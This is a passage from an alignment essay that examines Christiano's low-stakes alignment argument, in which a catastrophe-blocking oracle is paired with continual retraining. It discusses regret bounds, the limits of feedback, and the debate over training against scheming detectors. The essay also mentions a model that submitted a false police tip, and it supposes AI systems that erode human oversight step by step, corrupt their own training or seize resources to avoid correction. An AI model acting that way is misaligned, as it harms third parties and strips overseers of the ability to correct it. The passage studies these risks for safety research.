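M has to act on the principle, not just recite it. Mythos 5 could often give the right answer about harm when asked, which suggests that a model can know a principle without acting on it. Training on written reasoning may also make that reasoning less useful as evidence. Some people who compared OpenAI's o3 before and after safety training found the earlier version's reasoning easier to read, but the comparison doesn't establish that deliberative alignment caused the difference.

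The choice should depend partly on how serious the fault is. One defender of training against detectors would use them to reduce sloppy work and cheating, but would probably not release a model caught scheming. A critic replied that the everyday use is the main worry, because developers who train away ordinary faults with the same detector may lose their best evidence of scheming.

Companies have responded to recent incidents in different ways. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic said it was modifying its training after one of its models submitted a false tip to a police website. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when its researchers raised safety concerns. A delay gives people time to find the cause of a problem, but it does not improve the model.

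### When no single decision is catastrophic

The best defence of the original argument comes from *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), an essay Christiano wrote for a different purpose. He defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. When stakes are low, developers can use M, watch what it does, and keep retraining it on the situations that come up. If the city starts asking for tunnels instead of barriers, M may design tunnels badly for a while, but it will improve before the mistakes add up to much.

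Anyone with an oracle could try to create such a situation. C would block every catastrophic decision, so the remaining decisions would be low-stakes, and continued training would correct the ordinary mistakes. On this view, C only needs to make trial and error safe, without teaching M anything about good work.

Christiano also gives a more formal version. Suppose M makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of choosing y at step t if the system behaves in an aligned way at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single choice can make to this value, and let k be the delay, measured in decisions, before M can learn from what has happened. If yₜ is M's choice and yₜ* is the aligned system's choice, M's total shortfall is

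the sum over t of Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)

The goal is to keep this sum within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would then shrink as M makes more decisions.

If the constant is 1, each bad decision loses at most one unit, and M learns from each decision before making the next, then the bound on the total loss over 10,000 decisions is 100 units, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is 1,000 units, or 0.001 per decision. But if M has to wait 100 decisions before learning, the bound for the first 10,000 decisions rises to 10,000 units. The bound then guarantees nothing, because M could lose no more than that by making the worst choice every time.

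The value of ρ depends on where developers set C's threshold. If C blocks only decisions that would cost more than a billion dollars, M could still carry out a decision that costs nearly that much, and the bound for 10,000 decisions would be about 100 billion dollars. Lowering the threshold to a million dollars would reduce the bound to about 100 million. But C would then have to classify many more kinds of mistake correctly, including some that are hard to distinguish from reasonable risks.

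Christiano also acknowledged a gap in the mathematics. Researchers can prove bounds of this kind for gradient descent when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region, but a neural network's loss is not convex. He expected something similar to hold in practice, provided that an aligned model is not much harder to find through training than an unaligned one, and he knew of no experiments that contradicted this.

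A larger difficulty is that the method needs good feedback. Christiano's argument first assumes that developers can compute Uₜ exactly, but he says they cannot, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. If a cheap concrete takes thirty years to crumble, retraining every night does not help, because the concrete looks fine until then. Developers would have to rely on the best available estimate of its long-term value. Christiano considers finding a good objective the main unsolved part of the low-stakes problem, and C cannot supply one.

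Harm can also build up too slowly for anybody to notice. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and AI could still cause huge problems there if people could not understand the steps. Suppose each of a thousand decisions reduces people's remaining ability to oversee their AI systems by half a per cent. Together, the decisions would leave less than 1% of that ability. A perfect objective would penalise each step for its share of the damage, so this is another failure of feedback.

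The low-stakes assumption also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans. An oracle would have to classify such actions as catastrophic and block them in time. Otherwise M could use one apparently minor decision to prevent anyone from correcting the next one.

One later reviewer of the essay said, optimistically, that existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem. That is plausible for work whose quality people can judge soon after receiving it, and developers have made models much more helpful by repeatedly training them on such feedback. It is less plausible for alignment research, long-term planning and other work where a persuasive answer and a correct one look alike for years.

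If the feedback is good enough, the combination prevents catastrophe and gives the city barriers nearly as good as an aligned assistant would have designed. This satisfies the more demanding of the two meanings of "solving alignment" that concern results. But it does not make M aligned in Christiano's own sense, because M's goal might still be to flood the city.
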